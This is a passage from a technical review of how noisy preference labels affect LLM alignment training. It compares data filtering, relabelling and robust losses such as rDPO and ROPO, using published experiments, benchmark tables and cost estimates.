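The cleaner the data, the more accurate a filter has to be, and some of the signals that robust losses use would not be accurate enough to serve as filters. At a flip rate of 20 percent, deleting a fifth of the data helps only if more than 34 percent of the deleted labels are wrong. In the fifth that GAPO weighted lowest, 30.1 percent were wrong, so removing those pairs would have reduced the value of 10,000 pairs from 3,600 to about 3,390.

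An equally accurate filter helps more on clear pairs than on even ones. At a margin of 2, the 10,000 pairs are worth about 1,910 clean pairs of the same margin without the filter and 3,420 with it. This is a 79 percent improvement, compared with 42 percent on even pairs.

The comparison changes with unlimited data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear classifier trained on machine-made labels after an imperfect filter. If the filter keeps a share φ of correct labels and ψ of wrong ones, the classifier's accuracy reaches 100 percent when the labels' error rate before filtering is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ), and falls to 0 when it is above. This threshold is 50 percent without a filter and 69 percent with the filter in the example, which keeps 90 percent of correct labels and 40 percent of wrong ones.

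At an overall flip rate of 20 percent, enough data would make the filter unnecessary for ranking responses correctly. The filter is still needed for any kind of pair that annotators mislabel more than half the time, because no uniform loss can correct for a majority of wrong labels. If annotators mislabel 60 percent of such pairs and the filter works equally well on them, only 40 percent of the remaining labels are wrong, and training can learn the right answer.

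### What real filters look at

In the example, flags depend only on whether a label was flipped. A judge that compares the two responses can't produce flags like this on evenly matched pairs, where a flipped label looks the same as a genuine one. Useful flags on these pairs have to be based on other evidence, such as the annotator's record, the time spent on the task or a fault in one batch of files.

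When one response is better, a judge can catch flipped labels, but it also flags labels from people who honestly prefer the other response. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A and 20 percent of the labels are flipped, so that 56 percent of labels favour A. If a filter deletes 60 percent of the labels for B, 76 percent of the remaining labels favour A. This exaggerates a mild preference, and the (1 − 2ε)² rule doesn't account for that bias.

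Filtering also changes which prompts remain. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 pairs concern medicine, and the judge is unreliable on them, discarding half of the correctly labeled pairs and 60 percent of the flipped ones. The medical pairs then carry as much information as 107 clean pairs, down from 180 before filtering, even though the information in the dataset as a whole increases.

Removing hard examples can discard useful information. A clean label on an evenly matched pair carries more than five times as much information about the margin as one on a pair with a margin of 3. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, derive the test error of a linear classifier after filtering by difficulty. When data were plentiful and the labels excellent, keeping a small set of hard examples gave the lowest error. In the other three combinations of data size and label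 quality, keeping everything was best. But if the number of examples to keep is fixed, the labels are poor and the filter is excellent, then in their theory, keeping the easy ones is best. A team with noisy labels therefore shouldn't copy a filtering rule that worked on clean ones.

The flip rate used in the loss also has to match the filtered data. In the example, the filter lowers the flip rate from 20 to 10 percent. If the team still sets ε to 0.2 in rDPO, a true preference probability of 0.90 gets a target of 1.03, above the maximum of 1. If the team keeps the flagged pairs, it needs separate flip rates for flagged and unflagged pairs, so it has to audit a sample of each. When the flagged labels are nearly random, deleting them is simpler and loses almost no information.

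### Checking old labels or buying new ones

Filtering with existing models may be cheap, but human checks use money that could buy more pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, puts the cost of annotating one pair at $0.10 to $0.70, for 10 seconds to 5 minutes of work. At those prices, checking the 2,000 flagged labels would cost $200 to $1,400.

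If the checker is always right, checking a flagged label raises its value from 0.04 of a clean pair to 1, a gain of 0.96. A new pair from the original annotators, put through the same filter, adds 0.51 on average. Checking a flagged label is therefore better value than buying a new labelled pair if it costs less than about 1.9 times as much. Checking an unflagged label gains only 0.36, so it has to cost less than 0.7 times as much as a new pair. If the checker errs 5 percent of the time, the limit for flagged labels falls to 1.5.

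Checking pairs without flags to guide the choice is much less efficient. With three labels per pair, a budget of 10,000 labels covers 3,333 pairs. If errors are independent, majority voting roughly halves the flip rate, to 10.4 percent, but the dataset is equivalent to only about 2,090 clean pairs, compared with 3,600 when each pair gets one label. Three labels are better only when creating a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it. That is unlikely unless prompts are scarce, because language models write responses cheaply.

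*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for ordinary classification. In their theory, when unlabelled examples are free, it is best to collect one label per example if workers are right at least 82.5 percent of the time. In their experiments, single labels were best at much lower accuracy too. In one experiment, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed. Their method identified the guessers by comparing each worker's answers with the model's predictions. A standard method that compares workers only with one another improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five on a fixed budget. Repeated labels are therefore more useful to a team that has no other way to tell good annotators from bad.

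Several methods collect repeated labels for suspect examples. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) chooses which examples to relabel by how likely their labels are to be wrong. In tests by *ActiveLab* (2023), allowing relabelling, rather than labelling only new examples, made more difference when annotators were noisier. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats repeated answers from one expert as equivalent to answers from several annotators, which holds only if the expert doesn't keep making the same mistake.

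New pairs from the same source can also repeat old biases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial dataset brought almost no improvement, even though the (1 − 2ε)² rule gives every extra pair some value.

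## Experiments on filtering, relabelling and robust losses

These calculations assume that the team knows the flip rate and that wrong labels are the only fault in the data. Testing whether a robust loss can replace cleaning requires training four models, one with DPO and one with the robust loss on each of the original and cleaned datasets. If the loss can replace cleaning, the robust loss on the original data should do about as well as DPO on the cleaned data, and cleaning should add little to the robust loss.

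Very few experiments include all four models. Yeh and Li trained them on real annotation errors and removed the suspect pairs. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, trained them on artificially flipped labels and reversed the suspect ones. Newer tests of robust losses, such as those by Pan and colleagues and Cho and colleagues, mostly use labels that the researchers flipped themselves. As late as November 2026, Zhu and colleagues described robust losses and data filtering as separate lines of work.

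### Two studies from 2024

Gao and colleagues looked for remedies that leave the DPO loss unchanged. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model, T5-Large, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the team grouped into four pairs and labelled with a controlled amount of noise. Some runs flipped labels uniformly at random. Others made errors more likely on pairs with close rewards, either by drawing the label at random with probabilities that depended on the reward gap or by labelling with scores that contained random errors. At the same overall error rate, all three kinds of noise did similar harm.

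Stronger regularisation did not help. Raising β, which penalises divergence from the reference model more heavily, left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. The theory predicts this, since flipped labels already weaken the model's preferences much as a higher β does. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly lowered the win rate.

Filtering worked better. The team kept only the pairs whose reward gap gave a Bradley–Terry probability above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter removed more than half of the data and still raised the win rate at every noise rate when the errors were concentrated on close pairs. At 0.99, too little data remained and the win rate fell. The filter didn't help against uniform flips at any threshold.

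The filter failed against uniform flips because it evidently ranked pairs by the size of the quality gap and never checked the labels. At a threshold of 0.5 it kept every pair, whereas a check against the labels would have removed all the flipped ones, because the reward model defined the truth in this experiment. The share of uniform flips also stayed the same at every threshold. Liang and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as an argument against filtering with an outside reward model. The filter's success on close pairs is a best case, since no real team has access to the true rewards. Gao and colleagues tested no robust loss, so their results don't show whether one could have replaced the filter.

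In *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, Wang and colleagues averaged the margins from ten reward models, which took the labels into account. They split the HH-RLHF training pairs into ten groups by average margin and trained a new reward model on each group. The two groups with the lowest margins produced models that did worse than chance, but became useful training data once the team reversed their labels. Models trained on the next two groups did about as well as chance.

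Their main comparison covered four changes to ordinary reward-model training:

- reversing the suspect labels
- requiring a larger reward gap on pairs with a clear preference (an adaptive margin)
- doing both
- smoothing the labels of pairs with a negative average margin, together with the adaptive margin

The comparison did not include removing suspect labels. The three methods that treated these labels gave stable accuracy on validation labels from GPT-4, while accuracy fluctuated widely with ordinary training and with the adaptive margin alone. Reward models trained with the three methods also made reinforcement learning steadier when the team applied no penalty for diverging from the reference model. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting language models clearly more harmless than one trained with an ordinary reward model, but the gain in helpfulness was smaller.

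Wang and colleagues also tried standard methods for learning from noisy labels. They report, without giving figures, that these methods were poorly suited to preference data because they usually ignore differences between examples. The smoothing that worked used the ten reward models to choose which labels to smooth, so it needed the same information as a filter.

### Removal and relabelling in PrefCleanBench

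Yeh and Li built PrefCleanBench to compare 13 cleaning methods. They applied each method to four datasets, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO for one pass over the preference pairs. They scored the tuned models' responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. Its scale is arbitrary, and higher scores are better.

Ten of the methods form five pairs. In each pair, one version removes the suspect data and the other reverses its labels. The table gives the average scores for four of these pairs and for a method that ignores the labels.

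| Cleaning method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models, reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
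| Lowest margins, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest margins, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Across all five pairs of methods and four datasets, removal scored higher than reversal in 16 of 20 comparisons. Removal beat no cleaning in 13 of 20 cases, and reversal beat it in 3. Removal by majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the score on all four datasets.

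When Yeh and Li reversed the labels with the lowest margins, the score on the Anthropic data fell, although Wang and colleagues had found this useful on the same data. The results may differ because the teams reversed different numbers of labels. By the earlier calculation, reversal with a single flip rate beats deletion only if more than about 69 percent of the flagged labels are wrong. GPT-4 disagreed with 84 percent of the labels in Wang and colleagues' lowest-margin group, but with only about half of those with margins near zero. Yeh and Li reversed between 10 and 40 percent of the data, which can include many labels with margins near zero.

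Many flagged pairs also had faults that a new label can't fix. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a request for product descriptions that gave no information about the products, and the responses were usually generic or made up. Some flagged pairs had correct labels, so reversing them would have introduced errors.

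The size of the gains doesn't track the estimated rate of label errors. Removal by majority vote helped most on PKU-SafeRLHF, where Cleanlab flagged only 1.4 percent of the safety labels. Yeh and Li repeated the test with four other base models. Across all five models, including Llama3-8B, majority-vote removal raised the score in all ten runs on the Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF data, but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Some of the gain on the first two datasets may come from removing pairs in which both responses are harmful, which would help even if every label were correct.

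One result on PKU-SafeRLHF is hard to explain by label errors. Filtering by unanimous vote, which removes the pairs that all six reward models reject, cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27. Filtering by majority vote removes all of those pairs and more, yet it raised the score to 8.48. The tables have no error bars, so variation between training runs could account for some of this.

The benchmark also lacks a control that deletes pairs at random, which matters because cleaning shortens training. Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts discards more than 96 percent of the Anthropic data without using the labels, yet it raised the score from 6.00 to 6.72. With 64 pairs per update, that model received about 94 updates, compared with about 2,500 for the model trained on everything. Shorter training may itself have raised the score, and it could also have helped, to a lesser degree, every other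 method that removes data.

The evaluation has weaknesses too. Reward models chose the data and another reward model scored the results, so biases they share could inflate the measured benefit of voting. Majority-vote removal also helped in seven of eight comparisons when scored by two further reward models, but one of these comes from the same developer as a model on the voting committee. GPT-4o also compared responses to 200 prompts, but Yeh and Li count ties as successes, so a result above 50 percent does not necessarily mean the model improved. For example, the model whose score fell to 3.27 on PKU-SafeRLHF still had a "win-tie rate" of 52.5 percent.

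### Cleaning with DPO and with rDPO

Yeh and Li then repeated the training with seven other algorithms, including rDPO. These are the average scores before and after majority-vote removal:

| Dataset | DPO, original data | DPO, cleaned data | rDPO, original data | rDPO, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.00 | 7.29 | 4.24 | 5.39 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 3.66 | 3.79 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 4.90 | 6.04 |
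| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.81 | 6.16 |

rDPO did not replace cleaning in this experiment. On the original data, it scored between 0.6 and 3.6 points below DPO on cleaned data. Even after cleaning, it scored below DPO on the original data in all four cases.

Cleaning also helped rDPO about as much as it helped DPO on three of the four datasets. On the Anthropic data, for example, the gain was 1.15 points with rDPO and 1.29 with DPO. The gain was clearly smaller with rDPO only on PKU-SafeRLHF, at 1.14 points compared with 2.16 for DPO. If rDPO already handled most of the problems that the vote removes, its gain should have been smaller on all four datasets. Across all eight algorithms and four datasets, majority-vote removal raised the score in 30 of 32 cases.

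Yeh and Li suggest that a loss built for noisy labels benefits more from complex prompts than from cleaner labels, but their average scores give this little support. With rDPO, the vote did better on the Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets, and selection by complexity did better on the other two datasets.

The low rDPO scores may be due more to its settings than to the loss. The appendix lists a learning rate of 0.00005 and a β of 0.1 for preference training, but gives no value for ε. With ε at zero, rDPO is identical to DPO and should have scored about the same, so ε was probably above zero. If it was too high, rDPO would have made the model too certain of ordinary majority preferences, and even more so on the cleaned data.

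With these settings, all seven alternatives to DPO scored below it on the original Anthropic data, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, including IPO and SLiC, which do not correct for flipped labels. A learning rate that suited DPO but not the others would produce this pattern. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cleaning can improve an rDPO run whose settings may be poor, but weak evidence that it can improve a well-tuned one.

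### Relabelling and rDPO on artificial flips

Kong and colleagues obtained a much better result for rDPO. Their relabelling method, PerpCorrect, uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For each pair, it computes the logarithm of the chosen response's perplexity minus that of the rejected one. A high value suggests a wrong label, but only if the model already has some idea of what people prefer. The procedure therefore has several steps:

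1. Train a copy of the language model on about 50 pairs with verified labels.
2. Compute the perplexity difference for every pair in the noisy dataset and fit two bell curves to the values, one for correct labels and one for flipped ones.
3. Add the most clear-cut pairs to the training set, reversing the labels that look flipped, and train the copy again.
4. After several rounds, reverse every label on the wrong side of the point where the two curves cross.

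The main test used Llama2-7B and HH_Golden, a dataset whose paired responses differ widely in quality. 10 to 40 percent of the labels were flipped at random. The table shows the share of 654 test pairs that each tuned model ranked correctly.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 53.2 |
| cDPO | 96.0 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 65.6 |
| rDPO | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 90.5 |
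| DPO after relabelling | 97.5 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| cDPO after relabelling | 98.1 | 97.3 | 95.0 | 88.4 |
| rDPO after relabelling | 96.0 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Up to a flip rate of 30 percent, the accuracy of rDPO alone was within 1.6 points of DPO on relabelled data, and relabelling changed rDPO's accuracy by less than a point. These gaps are small, since the standard deviations between runs were mostly between 0.3 and 2 points. At 40 percent, relabelling added about 5 points to rDPO's accuracy. cDPO alone was much less accurate than DPO on relabelled data at every flip rate above 10 percent.

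This is the best published case for substitution, and the conditions closely matched rDPO's assumptions. The flips were uniform, and verified pairs were available for choosing ε. The quality gaps were also wide, so the true preferences were nearly certain and a target that is slightly too high does little damage. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure whether very large margins made the model's generated text worse, and the team didn't have a judge compare generated responses.

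rDPO did not save the team from collecting verified labels, since both approaches used them. Relabelling needed about 50. With 40 percent of labels flipped, DPO after relabelling reached 81 percent accuracy when the method had 10 verified pairs and 95 percent when it had 50. rDPO did save computation, because relabelling doubled the total running time from about 12 hours to 24. However, Kong and colleagues point out that choosing ε by cross-validation takes several training runs as well.

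The result did not carry over to OASST1, a collection of human-rated conversations in 35 languages. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, ranked 66.9 percent of test pairs correctly when trained with DPO, 64.0 percent with rDPO and 71.3 percent with DPO after relabelling. With 40 percent flipped, these figures fell to 52.4, 45.2 and 68.5 percent. rDPO did worse than plain DPO at all four flip rates, even though the flips were uniform here too. Its accuracy also had a high standard deviation, 6.6 points, at the highest rate. The correction makes the loss noisier as ε rises, which would matter most on data that is hard for the model to learn.

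The choice of method made less difference with a separate reward model. On HH_Golden with 10 percent of labels flipped, the ordinary reward loss reached 96.6 percent accuracy, compared with 95.9 for the rDPO correction and 96.4 after relabelling. With 40 percent flipped, its accuracy fell to 86.3 percent, compared with 90.6 for the correction and 93.2 after relabelling.

### Why rDPO beats DPO in some studies and not in others

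Without added label flips, rDPO beats DPO in some papers and loses to it in others. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who developed UDPO, found rDPO ahead in all six of their comparisons, by 2 to 14 points of win rate. Liang and colleagues found it behind in all six of theirs, by 0.6 to 3.6 points, but ahead in all six with 40 percent of labels flipped.

Differences between datasets can't fully explain the conflict. Chowdhury and colleagues and Wang, Liu and colleagues both found rDPO ahead on Anthropic's data, but Yeh and Li found it far behind on the same data. The first two teams tuned rDPO's settings. Liang and colleagues suspect that rDPO did worse than hoped in their tests because nobody knows a dataset's real flip rate.

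Learning rate is another possible cause. At the start of training, rDPO with ε = 0.4 gives each pair five times the weight that DPO does, so the same learning rate may produce larger steps. UDPO has the opposite problem, but rescaling its loss changed the average win rate by less than half a point. Optimisers such as Adam adjust each step to the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the loss by a constant has little effect on the steps.

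Adam doesn't cancel changes in the relative weights of pairs, and rDPO changes them in a way that affects the size of the margins. At a margin of 3, DPO's weight has fallen to 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training, while rDPO's weight at ε = 0.2 is still 0.38. With β = 0.1, a margin of 3 means that the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has moved by 30 from its value in the reference model, and rDPO keeps widening it. If DPO had stopped too early, the wider gap makes the model follow the learned preferences more consistently, which can raise the win rate. If DPO had already gone far enough, widening the gap may damage the model's writing. rDPO could therefore do better or worse than DPO for reasons unrelated to label errors.

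A fair comparison would include DPO with a smaller β, which also makes the model act more strongly on its preferences, and would report how far each model moved from the reference model. The results for IPO, which makes no correction for noise, suggest that these controls matter. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' TL;DR test with Llama-3.2-3B and no added flips, IPO led DPO by as much as rDPO did, so rDPO's lead there is weak evidence that its correction helped.

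Training length can also change the gap between methods. When Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on TL;DR with 20 percent of the preference labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 56.8 percent after one pass over the data to 48.6 percent after three. The win rate for their own method, ROPO, rose from 68.8 to 77.8 percent, so its lead grew from 12 points to 29. Kong and colleagues' DPO model, which had 53 percent accuracy with 40 percent of labels flipped, may also have trained long enough to memorise many wrong labels, which would make any remedy look better.

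Some baselines come from outside the experiment. Liang and colleagues report 90.6 percent for DPO with Mistral-7B on unflipped UltraFeedback labels, but this is the published score of Zephyr-7B-β, which another team trained. Liang and colleagues' own cDPO run on the same data scored 76.3 percent. The 14-point gap probably reflects different settings as well as different losses.

The choice of test labels can also reverse a ranking. When Wang and colleagues tested reward models on the original validation labels, which contain the same kinds of error as the training data, ordinary training scored higher than the methods that gave suspect labels special treatment. It lost that advantage on labels from GPT-4. A model can therefore score higher on held-out pairs from the same annotators by learning their mistakes.

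### The loss and the filter inside ROPO

ROPO combines a robust loss with a filter. To measure what each part contributes, Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, adding the parts one at a time. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| ROPO loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
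| ROPO loss, filter and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

The filter added less than the loss when labels were flipped, although Liang and colleagues call it the most effective part of ROPO. At a flip rate of 40 percent, the loss added 3.7 points and the filter another 1.7. At 20 percent, the loss added 1.4 and the filter another 0.6. Without added flips, the loss scored below the published DPO figure, and the largest gain came from the new responses that ROPO samples for dropped prompts. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 88 percent has a standard error of about one point, and most of the filter's gains are within that range.

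The order of the test also favoured the loss, because the team added the filter second and it could only reduce the damage that remained. No model combined the filter with plain DPO, so the experiment can't show whether the filter alone would have done as well as the loss, or test the claim that the filter needs the robust loss to find wrong labels.

Bukharin and colleagues tested a filter without a robust loss and got mixed results. Both filters relied on models trained on the same noisy labels, whereas the majority vote in PrefCleanBench used six external reward models.

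### Practice and cost

There is little published advice on using robust losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the rDPO loss and advises that ε between 0.05 and 0.2 covers most real annotation noise. That range is too wide to use without measuring the flip rate. Setting ε to 0.2 when the real rate is 0.05 turns every preference above about 83 percent into a certainty, while setting it to 0.05 when the real rate is 0.2 corrects very little of the noise.

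Automatic filtering costs little compared with human labelling. Yeh and Li estimate that having GPT-4o check the 160,000 Anthropic pairs costs about $350, roughly a fifth of a cent per pair. Scoring the dataset with all six reward models takes less than 6 hours on four Nvidia H200 processors, about as long as four preference-training runs on the same machine, which take less than 1.5 hours each. Training eight reward models on the data itself and then scoring every pair takes up to 16 hours. Trying four values of ε for rDPO, as Chowdhury and colleagues did, would take about as long as the six-model scoring, but a team would have to repeat that search for each new model, whereas it can reuse a cleaned dataset.
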